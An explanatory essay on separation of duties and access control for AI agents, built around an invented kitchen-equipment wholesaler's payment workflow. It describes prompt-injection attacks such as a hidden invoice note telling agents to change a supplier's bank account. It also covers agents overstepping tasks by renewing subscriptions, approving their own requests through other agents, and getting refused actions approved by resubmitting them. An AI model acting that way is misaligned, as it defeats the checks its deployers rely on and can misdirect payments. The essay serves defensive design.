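# Separation of duties and access control for AI agents inside organisations

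## What separation of duties and access control are, and what AI agents change

Access control determines who may use a computer system and what they may do with it. Separation of duties is an older idea, taken from bookkeeping, in which an organisation divides a sensitive operation so that no party can complete it alone. Offices usually combine the two. For example, a clerk who enters a supplier's invoice cannot also send the payment, partly because the finance manual forbids it and partly because the payment system blocks it.

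Separation of duties and access control were developed for people and for programs that follow steps a programmer fixed in advance. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on real systems, so it fits neither description. Companies now let agents read records, change them and spend money, and each of these abilities requires someone to give the agent access. Some existing safeguards work for agents with almost no change, but others rely on facts about people that are not true of software.

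### Identity, credentials and permission

The examples use an invented company, a kitchen-equipment wholesaler that buys from a few hundred suppliers. Its accounts department pays them in four steps: creating the supplier in the accounting system with its bank details, entering an invoice from that supplier, approving the invoice after comparing it with the order, and releasing the payment. Some of these steps are dangerous for the same person to control, since anyone who can both create a supplier and release a payment can pay a supplier that does not exist. The company now wants agents to take over parts of the work.

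Each step reaches the accounting system as a request, and the system has to check who is making it and whether they are allowed to. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the person, program or agent that the system recognises as making the request. They also called it "the unit of accountability", because the principal is what investigators find in the log when something goes wrong.

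A credential is anything that lets its holder act as a given principal, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The system checks the credential but cannot tell who is holding it. If the purchasing manager lends her password to an agent, the accounting system gives the agent all her permissions and logs its actions under her name.

A service account is an account used by a program instead of a person, such as the one the wholesaler's nightly job uses to copy bank statements into the ledger. These accounts often have standing permissions and a key that stays valid for years, so someone in a hurry may connect an agent through an existing one. The agent then gets all of the account's permissions, most of which its task doesn't need, and nobody reading the log afterwards can tell the agent's actions from the nightly job's.

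An agent may also be able to do much more than its settings page lists. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission, which is one policy entry allowing one specific operation, from authority, which is the whole scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. For agents, it helps to extend this to effective authority, which is everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a single permission, to read the accounts mailbox. If password-reset links for the bank's website arrive there and the agent can open web pages, its effective authority may well include the bank account.

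### Where the two principles come from

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One was least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job needs. Current practice adds that they should have those privileges only for as long as the job needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage an accident or error can cause. Their second reason was that fewer programs hold each privilege, so there are fewer to examine when someone suspects misuse.

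Another of the eight principles was separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this observation was relevant to computers. Once the lock is in place, different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. The principle is not confined to people, since they included programs among the possible key-holders.

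The commercial version came twelve years later, in a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney that compared military and commercial security policy. They argued that military rules dealt mainly with keeping secrets, while a business worries more about somebody falsifying its records. They took two defences from accounting practice. Users should change important data only through programs that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does, and different people should perform the different parts of a transaction. In their example of a purchase, which resembles the wholesaler's four steps, one person authorises the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and another authorises payment.

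That October, several professional and government bodies, including the National Bureau of Standards (now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), sponsored a three-day workshop on the integrity of computer records. The workshop was a response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Accountants and computer scientists had been using different names for much the same tools. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* compares the two vocabularies in a table, where separation of duty is a special case of authorisation in which two different people are trusted only when they act together.

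Today the usual reference for separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must draw on and many private firms also use. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that require separation, and to define access to its systems to support that separation. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". For example, security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together.

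AC-5 is dated in referring to the duties of "individuals", whereas AC-6, the control on least privilege, explicitly covers processes acting on behalf of users. Someone who read AC-5 narrowly could pass a company in which Anna enters invoices and Ben approves them, without noticing that both have delegated their tasks to the same agent.

### Why divided duties work among people

A clerk at the wholesaler who wants to pay a fictitious supplier needs the approver's help, and asking for it is risky because the approver may refuse and report the conversation.

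Two people also have to miss an honest mistake before it goes through. Suppose the clerk and the approver each overlook one faulty invoice in twenty. If their lapses are independent, both will miss about one faulty invoice in four hundred. Each also knows that a colleague will look at the work, which has some effect even on days when the colleague barely looks, because people behave better when they might be caught.

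Fear of being caught does not deter software, which has no job or reputation to lose. The people who deployed it do, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. That gives the deployer a reason to set the agent up carefully, but the deployer is usually absent when it acts.

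With AI agents, a second check protects against mistakes only to the extent that the two checks fail on different invoices. Two copies of one model may well misread the same misleading PDF in the same way. In the worst case, the second copy misses everything the first missed, and the rate of missed mistakes goes from one in four hundred back to one in twenty. A plain program that compares the bank account on the invoice with the one on file adds more protection, because it would fail for different reasons.

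AI agents most change the need for an accomplice. An outsider who can get one document in front of two agents may be able to steer both, without the agents conspiring and without having to recruit anyone who might report it. Keeping credentials separate still protects as fully as before. If releasing a payment takes a credential that the invoice-entry agent cannot reach, then taking over that agent does not release the payment. This holds for software as it does for people, because it depends on where the credentials are, not on the character of whoever holds them.

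### A permitted step that nobody authorised

OpenAI compares three ways of processing the same invoices. An employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. A conventional program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

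Then a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would interrupt invoice processing. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone more senior. The conventional program stops because none of its rules covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and try to pay. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, in which case the payment passes every check. But renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

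The checks covered the vendor and the amount, but not whether this purchase belonged to the task. No attacker or stolen password was involved. An employee makes that judgement about the task from experience of the job, and the conventional program's programmer made it in advance by leaving renewals out. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments, so that ordinary invoices still go through.

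Eager human assistants with company cards have always renewed things they should not have. The example is also hypothetical, so it is no evidence of how often agents do the same. Still, there are reasons to expect the problem to be more general with agents. Zhou and Zhang point out that a user gives an agent a goal and the agent selects the operations. Two routes to the same goal can touch different data and have different side effects. An agent preparing a report might process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which would disclose them to another party. The report could arrive on time either way, so its arrival does not show that the agent stayed within its bounds.

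This also makes least privilege harder to apply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so at installation its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check that the list is accurate. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so there is no such code to read. Their example is a request to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that page and write in that comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change.

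### The confused deputy and prompt injection

The subscription agent misjudged its task on its own, but attackers can deliberately cause similar errors. The classic account of how they do it predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

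The compiler had the right to access that file and used it on behalf of a customer who did not. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler acting with two sets of authority, the customer's and its own, and having no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and had none for the billing file. Some current token protocols have a related aim.

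The wholesaler's invoice agent is a deputy in this position, because it has authority inside the accounting system and reads documents from outsiders. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a CV with a hidden line directing the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details.

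Language models have no equivalent of the main defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent that attack by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately. Engineers at first hoped to treat prompt injection the same way, but language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Detecting injections, training models to give priority to real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. The NCSC therefore prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Computers have long kept code and data in the same memory, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang,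 Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse form of this weakness in agents, where ordinary text drives the reasoning itself.

Designers also can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use it. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but they concede that it is hard for current systems to establish the origin. Zhou and Zhang propose that information can influence a decision without granting authority, a principle that is easier to apply at the wholesaler. For example, an invoice that supplies a new bank account number cannot authorise anyone to start paying into that account.

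### Written rules and enforced limits

That principle must be backed by organisational safeguards or enforced controls. An organisational safeguard is a rule about workflow or credentials that works only while people follow it. An enforced control is a technical limit that a system outside the agent applies, whatever the agent or its user intends.

The same measure can be a written rule or a technical check. For example, a finance manual might say that an agent must not approve its own invoices. That works if the person who sets up the agent reads the manual and leaves out the approval role, and if nobody later adds that role to clear a backlog. The payment system can instead enforce the rule by storing which principal entered each invoice and refusing an approval from the same one, even when an agent has misread its task or accepted a hidden instruction.

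Writing the rule into the agent's instructions does not enforce it, because the model will probably comply but may not. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. A second model that reviews the first one's proposals has the same limitation. OpenAI classes such reviews as advisory. They can spot ambiguity and recommend that a person take a look, but OpenAI advises against making them the only protection where an effect must not occur automatically. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975, writing that devices that prevent mistakes are often essential but offer little protection if a user can deliberately bypass them.

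Organisational safeguards still matter. Somebody has to decide that entering and approving invoices should be separate before anyone can program the check, which is why AC-5 requires documented duties as well as access settings. Enforced controls also depend on people's habits more than they appear to. The wholesaler's payment system compares the principal that entered an invoice with the one that approved it. If the agent enters an invoice under its own account and approves it with a login that a manager lent it, the system records two different principals and allows the payment.

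## Listing what each agent can reach and which powers must be kept apart

Before the wholesaler divides any duties, it needs to know what each agent can reach. Comparing who entered an invoice with who approved it does little good if the agent can use a manager's login as well as its own. The wholesaler should first list the agents and their tools, then trace the credentials each agent can get at. Next, it should write down what each agent could cause to happen and mark the effects nobody can undo. Finally, it should mark the combinations of powers that no single party may hold.

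### Agents, tools and credentials

OpenAI recommends an inventory that covers pilots as well as agents in daily use. It should record each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Such lists go out of date quickly. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role to find problems, then adds write access so it can fix them too, without rethinking the role. A connector that only reads today may also offer a write action after an update.

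Staff also run agents that nobody has listed, and scanning company computers finds only some of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested several detectors on twelve agents and nine harmless workloads. The detector that looks for signatures of known products flagged none of the agents, since none were known products. A rule based on behaviour found ten but also flagged four of the harmless workloads. The test was small, but it suggests that a company should also ask each department what it runs and review the keys the company has issued.

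The next step is to trace the agent's own credentials, any in files or settings it can read, and any that its tools use on its behalf. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If the user connects it with an older type of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for every repository open to that user, although summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. At the wholesaler, if the payment agent's server has the nightly job's key in a configuration file, the key belongs on the agent's list even if the agent has never opened the file.

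### Effects, and which of them are permanent

Parkinson and colleagues describe effective authority as the set of operations an agent can bring about at a given moment, each paired with a resource. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipients and the magnitude, because it distinguishes permission to use an interface from the consequence of using it. The payment agent's permission might be "use the payment interface", while the effect is "send up to £5,000 from the current account to any supplier on file", which a finance manager can judge. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so reading a document and sending it elsewhere need separate lines in the list.

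An AI agent's settings page is a poor guide to what the agent can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and determined which ones three coding agents could bring about in 13 configurations. One of the three, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that stops its main agent from editing files in the ordinary way but leaves the command line available, so it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode. The Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line, and there the number fell from 552 to 76. Someone who relied on the modes' names would have recorded both as restricted.

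The list should also include what each agent can approve. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it, which an ordinary permission review can miss.

Then the company marks the effects that it could not reverse. It can delete a wrongly entered invoice, but it may never recover a payment, and it can't take back a price list that an outsider has seen. A changed bank account is a less clear case because the accounts department can correct the record, but any payment made in the meantime goes to the wrong place, so I would mark it too.

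OpenAI offers three measures for comparing agents. An agent's reachable surface covers the systems and data it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with the security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision.

Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent can reach the bank connection and every supplier on file, which together make up its reachable surface. The payment system releases only approved invoices and holds anything above £5,000 for a manager. The effective blast radius is then whatever can still go wrong with approved invoices of £5,000 or less, such as paying them twice. The £5,000 threshold applies to each payment, so without a daily limit the agent could release twenty payments of that size before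 the manager saw any of them. The maximum completed effect is therefore at least £100,000.

### How many parties a payment takes

The last step is to mark the combinations. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007), gave the rule an exact form. Take a task that needs permissions p₁ to pₙ, and choose a number k from 2 to n. The rule holds if no group of fewer than k principals together has all n permissions. It is enough to test groups of k − 1, since removing a member never adds a permission. In symbols, for every choice of principals u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

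P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

where P(u) is the set of permissions that u has. For agents, P(u) should be everything in the agent's effective authority.

Li and colleagues applied this to Clark and Wilson's purchasing example. They required at least three people for the four steps, and added a second rule that nobody may both order goods and authorise payment for them. Their sample company breaks the first rule. Alice and Bob can perform all four steps between them, partly because Bob's role in quality control also lets him place orders.

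The wholesaler can do the same with three agents. An intake agent creates suppliers and enters their invoices, an approval agent approves invoices, and a payment agent releases payments. If each agent has its own credential and cannot reach the others' credentials, all three must act to pay a new supplier.

Suppose the approval and payment agents share one service account. That account must be able to approve and release payments, so either agent can do both, and the intake agent needs only one of those agents to complete a payment. If an administrator then leaves a token in a folder that all three agents can read, any one of them can complete a payment alone.

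| Arrangement | Intake agent can | Approval agent can | Payment agent can | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | create, enter | approve | release | 3 |
| Approval and payment agents share a service account | create, enter | approve, release | approve, release | 2 |
| All can read an administrator's token | all four steps | all four steps | all four steps | 1 |

The workflow diagram would look the same in all three cases. Which agents share an account also matters. If the intake and payment agents had shared the account, the count would still be two, but a single agent could have created a fictitious supplier and paid it once the invoice was approved. A second rule, with k = 2 for creating suppliers and releasing payments, would catch that.

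Chen and colleagues made the same kind of count for real products by finding the smallest groups of principals that could bring about each outcome. In the two approval modes of Codex, another coding agent, 279 of 597 possible outcomes needed both the assistant and a reviewer. In Full Access mode, the number of possible outcomes rose only to 599, but the share that the assistant could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. Adding agents did not increase the number of principals needed, because assistants that Codex started as helpers inherited the main assistant's permissions, so each was one more principal able to act alone. A second payment agent at the wholesaler would likewise add no check if it had the same credential as the first.

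### Why the rule is hard to check, and when it isn't

Li and colleagues proved that checking the rule is coNP-complete in general. Once someone has identified a group that violates it, adding up the group's permissions easily confirms the violation, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that no such group exists.

However, the running time of the straightforward method grows exponentially only in k, which is usually small. With k = 2, the company checks each principal separately. With k = 3, it checks pairs, and 35 staff and agents make 595 pairs, which a short script can check almost instantly. Even a thousand principals make only about half a million. With k = 6, the company would have to check groups of five, and a thousand principals make about eight trillion of those.

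As a shortcut, many access systems declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may have both. This is quick to check because the system looks at one user at a time. But Li and colleagues showed that working out whether a set of exclusions guarantees the rule is coNP-complete too, even in the simplest case, where the exclusions cover pairs of roles and k is 2. No exclusion helps if one role has all the permissions. Tan and Ray (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, found that the safety problem for a more recent access-control model is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm far outperforms brute force under realistic assumptions, but real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case. With only a few agents, the wholesaler is better off counting directly.

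### Static and dynamic separation

The rule so far is a form of static separation. It restricts which permissions people may assign, and the company can check it before any agent runs. Dynamic separation restricts how principals use the permissions they have. One example is the payment system's check on who entered an invoice. The check relies on that invoice's history, so the person who entered it may still approve other invoices, which suits a small office where colleagues cover for each other.

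The US standard for role-based access control, where users get permissions through roles such as "accounts clerk", includes a different version of separation of duties. A user may have two conflicting roles but may not activate both in one session. Li and colleagues objected that this does not separate duties at all, because a user can enter an invoice as a clerk, log out, and log back in as an approver. They regard session limits as a form of least privilege. The objection is stronger for agents, which can start a new session in moments, so the wholesaler should attach to each invoice a record of who has handled it.

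Session limits are still useful for agents because whatever an agent reads during a session stays in the text its model works from and can influence everything it does afterwards.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a hidden instruction in its input can cause it to misuse those systems or leak the data. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

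The wholesaler's intake agent satisfies the k = 3 rule but breaks this one, because it reads outsiders' invoices, works inside the accounting system and creates suppliers there. A person could confirm each new supplier and each invoice it enters. A company can also list banned combinations of permissions. The example policy in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) bans combining permission to read the database with permission to send external email or make web requests. A filter removes the email or web permission from any set that contains such a combination.

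Agents need to be checked as a team as well as individually, because they pass text to each other. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes building an accounts-payable team of five agents, each of which kept the Rule of Two on its own. To check the whole team, a reviewer draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write something that the second reads, whether in a message or in a shared record. The reviewer then follows the arrows from untrusted text and from private data, and flags any agent that can be reached from both and can also change something. Four of the five agents failed this check. Email text reached the invoice agent and then the coordinator, and it reached the approval and payment agents through notes in a shared ledger.

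Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the agents had already approved the invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Replacing the email agent with a small program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier brought both figures to zero. The rates come from one team, one email and an older, small model, so they are weak evidence about other systems. The flagged paths would exist with any model, because they depend on who can write to whom.

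Parisel recommends treating any direct channel between agents as two-way, because an agent that hands out a task also reads the answer. These channels also matter for ordinary approvals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites the concern that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

### What an agent has already read

Taking away an agent's access to a file does not remove what it has read from its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session's properties be "sticky". Once a session has taken in private data or untrusted text, it is treated as exposed to that material until someone discards its whole context, and any sub-agents inherit this status. Otherwise an agent could read the wholesaler's supplier contracts, give up its access, and then ask for permission to send email, without ever having both permissions at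 once.

In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction tells a coding agent to publish private code. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, and the system later withdraws that access. Fifteen minutes after that, the agent asks to post to a public repository, and the system refuses because the session has already taken in private data. The simulation shows how the rule is meant to work but doesn't show how well it would work in a real deployment.

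Li and colleagues describe an older problem with the same structure. In their example, Bob places an order, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. They suggest either clearing unfinished transactions before revoking a permission or keeping a history of who did what.

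Sticky properties also block legitimate work. A programmer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material and passes it to a separate session. The proposal also seems stricter than necessary in counting an outward channel permanently, even after it has been closed. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and then switch to internal systems with its outward communication disabled. That is reasonable if the agent cannot switch back, because data it reads later cannot leave through a closed channel.

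### What the count leaves out

The k-principal rule sets how many parties must take part but not who they are, so three temporary workers satisfy k = 3 just as three accountants do. Wang and Li studied policies that also set qualifications, which would let a company require that one of the three be a manager. The k-principal rule also counts two agents running on the same model as two parties, which may be too lenient.

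The count also does not cover whether a permitted step is correct. The approval agent in Alhindi's team can approve a false invoice without failing any permission check. Meta likewise excludes agents' own mistakes from the Rule of Two's protection, so the rule would not reliably have stopped the agent that renewed a subscription on its own initiative.

The result also depends on which task the rule covers. Suppose the wholesaler has a person create suppliers, one agent enter invoices, and another agent both approve them and release payments. No two of these three have all four permissions between them, so the rule holds with k = 3. But paying a supplier already on file takes only the last three permissions, which the two agents have between them. The company therefore needs a separate rule for each task that moves money.

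A credential missing from the map can make the count of parties needed to bring about an outcome too high. Chen and colleagues note that it can never make the count too low, because finding a missed route can only add to the groups able to bring about the outcome. Parkinson and colleagues call complete coverage their most demanding assumption, because tools can keep credentials that the system issuing permissions has no record of.

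## Dividing work and approvals among people and agents

If a payment requires three parties, the wholesaler has to choose a person, an agent or a fixed program for each step. It also has to decide whether one agent's approval of another agent's work counts as a check.

### Four roles and who can fill them

A sensitive operation can involve four roles. The proposer works out what should happen and requests it, the approver decides whether to allow it, the executor carries it out, and the auditor reviews the records afterwards. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes software with the same division, in which a planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor runs them, and an independent auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

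Agents are well suited to proposing actions, for example when processing invoices. Suppliers send invoices in hundreds of layouts, which fixed programs handle badly and clerks take a long time to work through. A wrong proposal does little harm if a check catches it before it takes effect.

Carrying out an approved action takes no judgement, so a fixed program is usually a better choice than an agent. The wholesaler's payment agent has nothing useful to decide, and any decision it makes could lead it to pay the wrong amount. A program can send exactly the payment the approver saw and refuse anything else.

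An auditor checks payments too late to stop them, but can see patterns that no single approval shows, such as ten invoices just under £5,000 from one supplier. A program can compare every payment with the bank statement, an agent can read the emails related to unusual payments, and a person can decide how to respond. None of the three should be able to alter the records.

The approver is the hardest to choose.

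| Approver | Speed and cost | Good at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Immediate, almost free | Questions with a written rule, such as whether the bank account matches the one on file | Misses whatever the rules leave out |
| Agent | Seconds, cheap enough to check every action | Reading and comparing documents | May repeat the proposer's mistake or follow a hidden instruction |
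| Person | Minutes to hours, expensive | New commitments and unusual cases | Stops reading when there are too many requests |

How much approval an action needs depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which an agent can act without asking if the system can restore what was there before, or if a person has already limited the action's reach, for example by naming the websites it may contact. Everything else goes to review by default. Under these rules, the wholesaler's intake agent could enter an invoice without asking, because the accounts department can delete it.

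The exemption for actions with limited reach should be applied more cautiously. Eisenach and colleagues concede that sending data to a permitted destination can still disclose information that should be withheld. Likewise, a payment to a supplier on file is as permanent as any other, so the wholesaler should still require approval for it.

### What two agents may share

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites Microsoft guidance that recommends using several agents where compliance rules call for separation. The guidance gives the example of financial firms in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. How much the second agent adds depends on what it shares with the first.

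If two agents with separate duties share a credential, either can do the other's part. If the same administrator sets up both, that person's misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an administrator who believes an email is enough to confirm new bank details will probably set up both agents to accept one. The same can happen with two administrators if one copies the other's prompt.

Claude Code is a coding agent, and its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a second model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this second model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Those files and pages are the text most likely to carry an attack, and withholding them prevents a hidden instruction in one of them from reaching the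 second model directly.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's own explanations either, because the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the reviewer was worse at catching overreaching actions. Without that text, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. As in Alhindi's repaired team, the wholesaler could give its approval agent only the extracted invoice fields, along with the order and the supplier's record.

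Wherever one agent can instruct another, there is a risk that agents will approve their own requests by routing them through each other. This can happen in Claude Code without any bad intent. When the main agent hands part of a task to a helper, its instruction takes the place of the user's, so everything the main agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a reviewer at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare the instruction with the user's request, and again when the helper returns its results.

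At the wholesaler, the intake agent might tell the approval agent that the purchasing manager has confirmed a new account. The approval agent should ignore such messages and look for the confirmation in the accounting system, where only the manager can enter it. Each invoice's record should also name whoever started the work, so that an agent does not count as a second party when it approves a request it started.

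An agent can also get past a reviewer by repeating its request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a test in which three models each judged the same 150 cases five times, with instructions to require explicit approval for anything dangerous. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that can resubmit a refused payment may therefore get it approved without changing anything, so a refusal should stand until a person lifts it.

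### Whether different models make different mistakes

When the same model does and reviews the work, the natural remedy is to have a different model review it, though models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Review by a different model is already easy to set up. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an OpenAI plugin that lets Claude Code send its work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for review.

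Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not be better checks on each other.

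Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Switching to a different kind of automated judge, such as a decision model, may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between decision models and language models.

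For a company, the figure that matters is how often both checkers miss the same fault. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the first checker wrongly accepts a share p₁ of faulty items and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains, which gives the earlier figure of one missed invoice in four hundred. If ρ is 1, the second checker adds nothing.

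Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. For part of the study, they read the judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

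### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the wholesaler's agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 200 are bad. A reviewer that misses 10% of the bad ones lets 20 through, while one that shares the proposer's blind spots and misses 60% lets 120 through. Testing both reviewers on a general collection of faulty invoices might show no difference, because shared blind spots matter only for faults the proposer also missed.

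The formula connects this example to the measured correlations. Suppose 2,000 faulty invoices arrive and the proposer wrongly accepts 10% of them, which gives the 200 bad actions. The reviewer would also accept 10% if it checked all 2,000.

| Correlation between errors | Share of the proposer's mistakes the reviewer misses | Bad actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 33% | 67 |
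| 0.36 (same family) | 42% | 85 |
| 0.56 | 60% | 120 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 |

The two measured correlations come from true-or-false statements, so they are only a rough guide to invoices. They suggest that 20 is too optimistic for two language models and that 120 is plausible. The reviewer's accuracy matters at least as much as its model family. Halving its error rate to 5% within the same family would let 57 bad actions through, while switching families and keeping the error rate at 10% would let 67 through.

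Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a Claude model. One review by the Claude model in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the Claude model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company did no better than the Claude model reviewing its own work.

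The study's single author could not check the same-model results against raw output, and the headline figures come from one set of runs. Across the other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Mixed pairs did better throughout, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

### Models judging their own work

If a company has only one model, it can at least avoid having an agent approve its own work within the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same action in different settings. In one test, models rated code patches for correctness. They rated a correct patch higher than a faulty one 99% of the time when the patch appeared in a new conversation. That fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response, and ratings rose more for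 faulty patches than for correct ones.

In another test, the code contained a vulnerability that the model had added because of a hidden instruction. The model was up to five times as likely to approve the code when it judged it in the conversation that produced it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the leniency seems to come from the conversation itself. Khullar and colleagues note that their examples are fairly easy to fix by moving the action into a new conversation, which takes little more than another call to the model. But a model that misunderstands an invoice can still misunderstand it again in a new conversation.

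### What agent reviewers are good for

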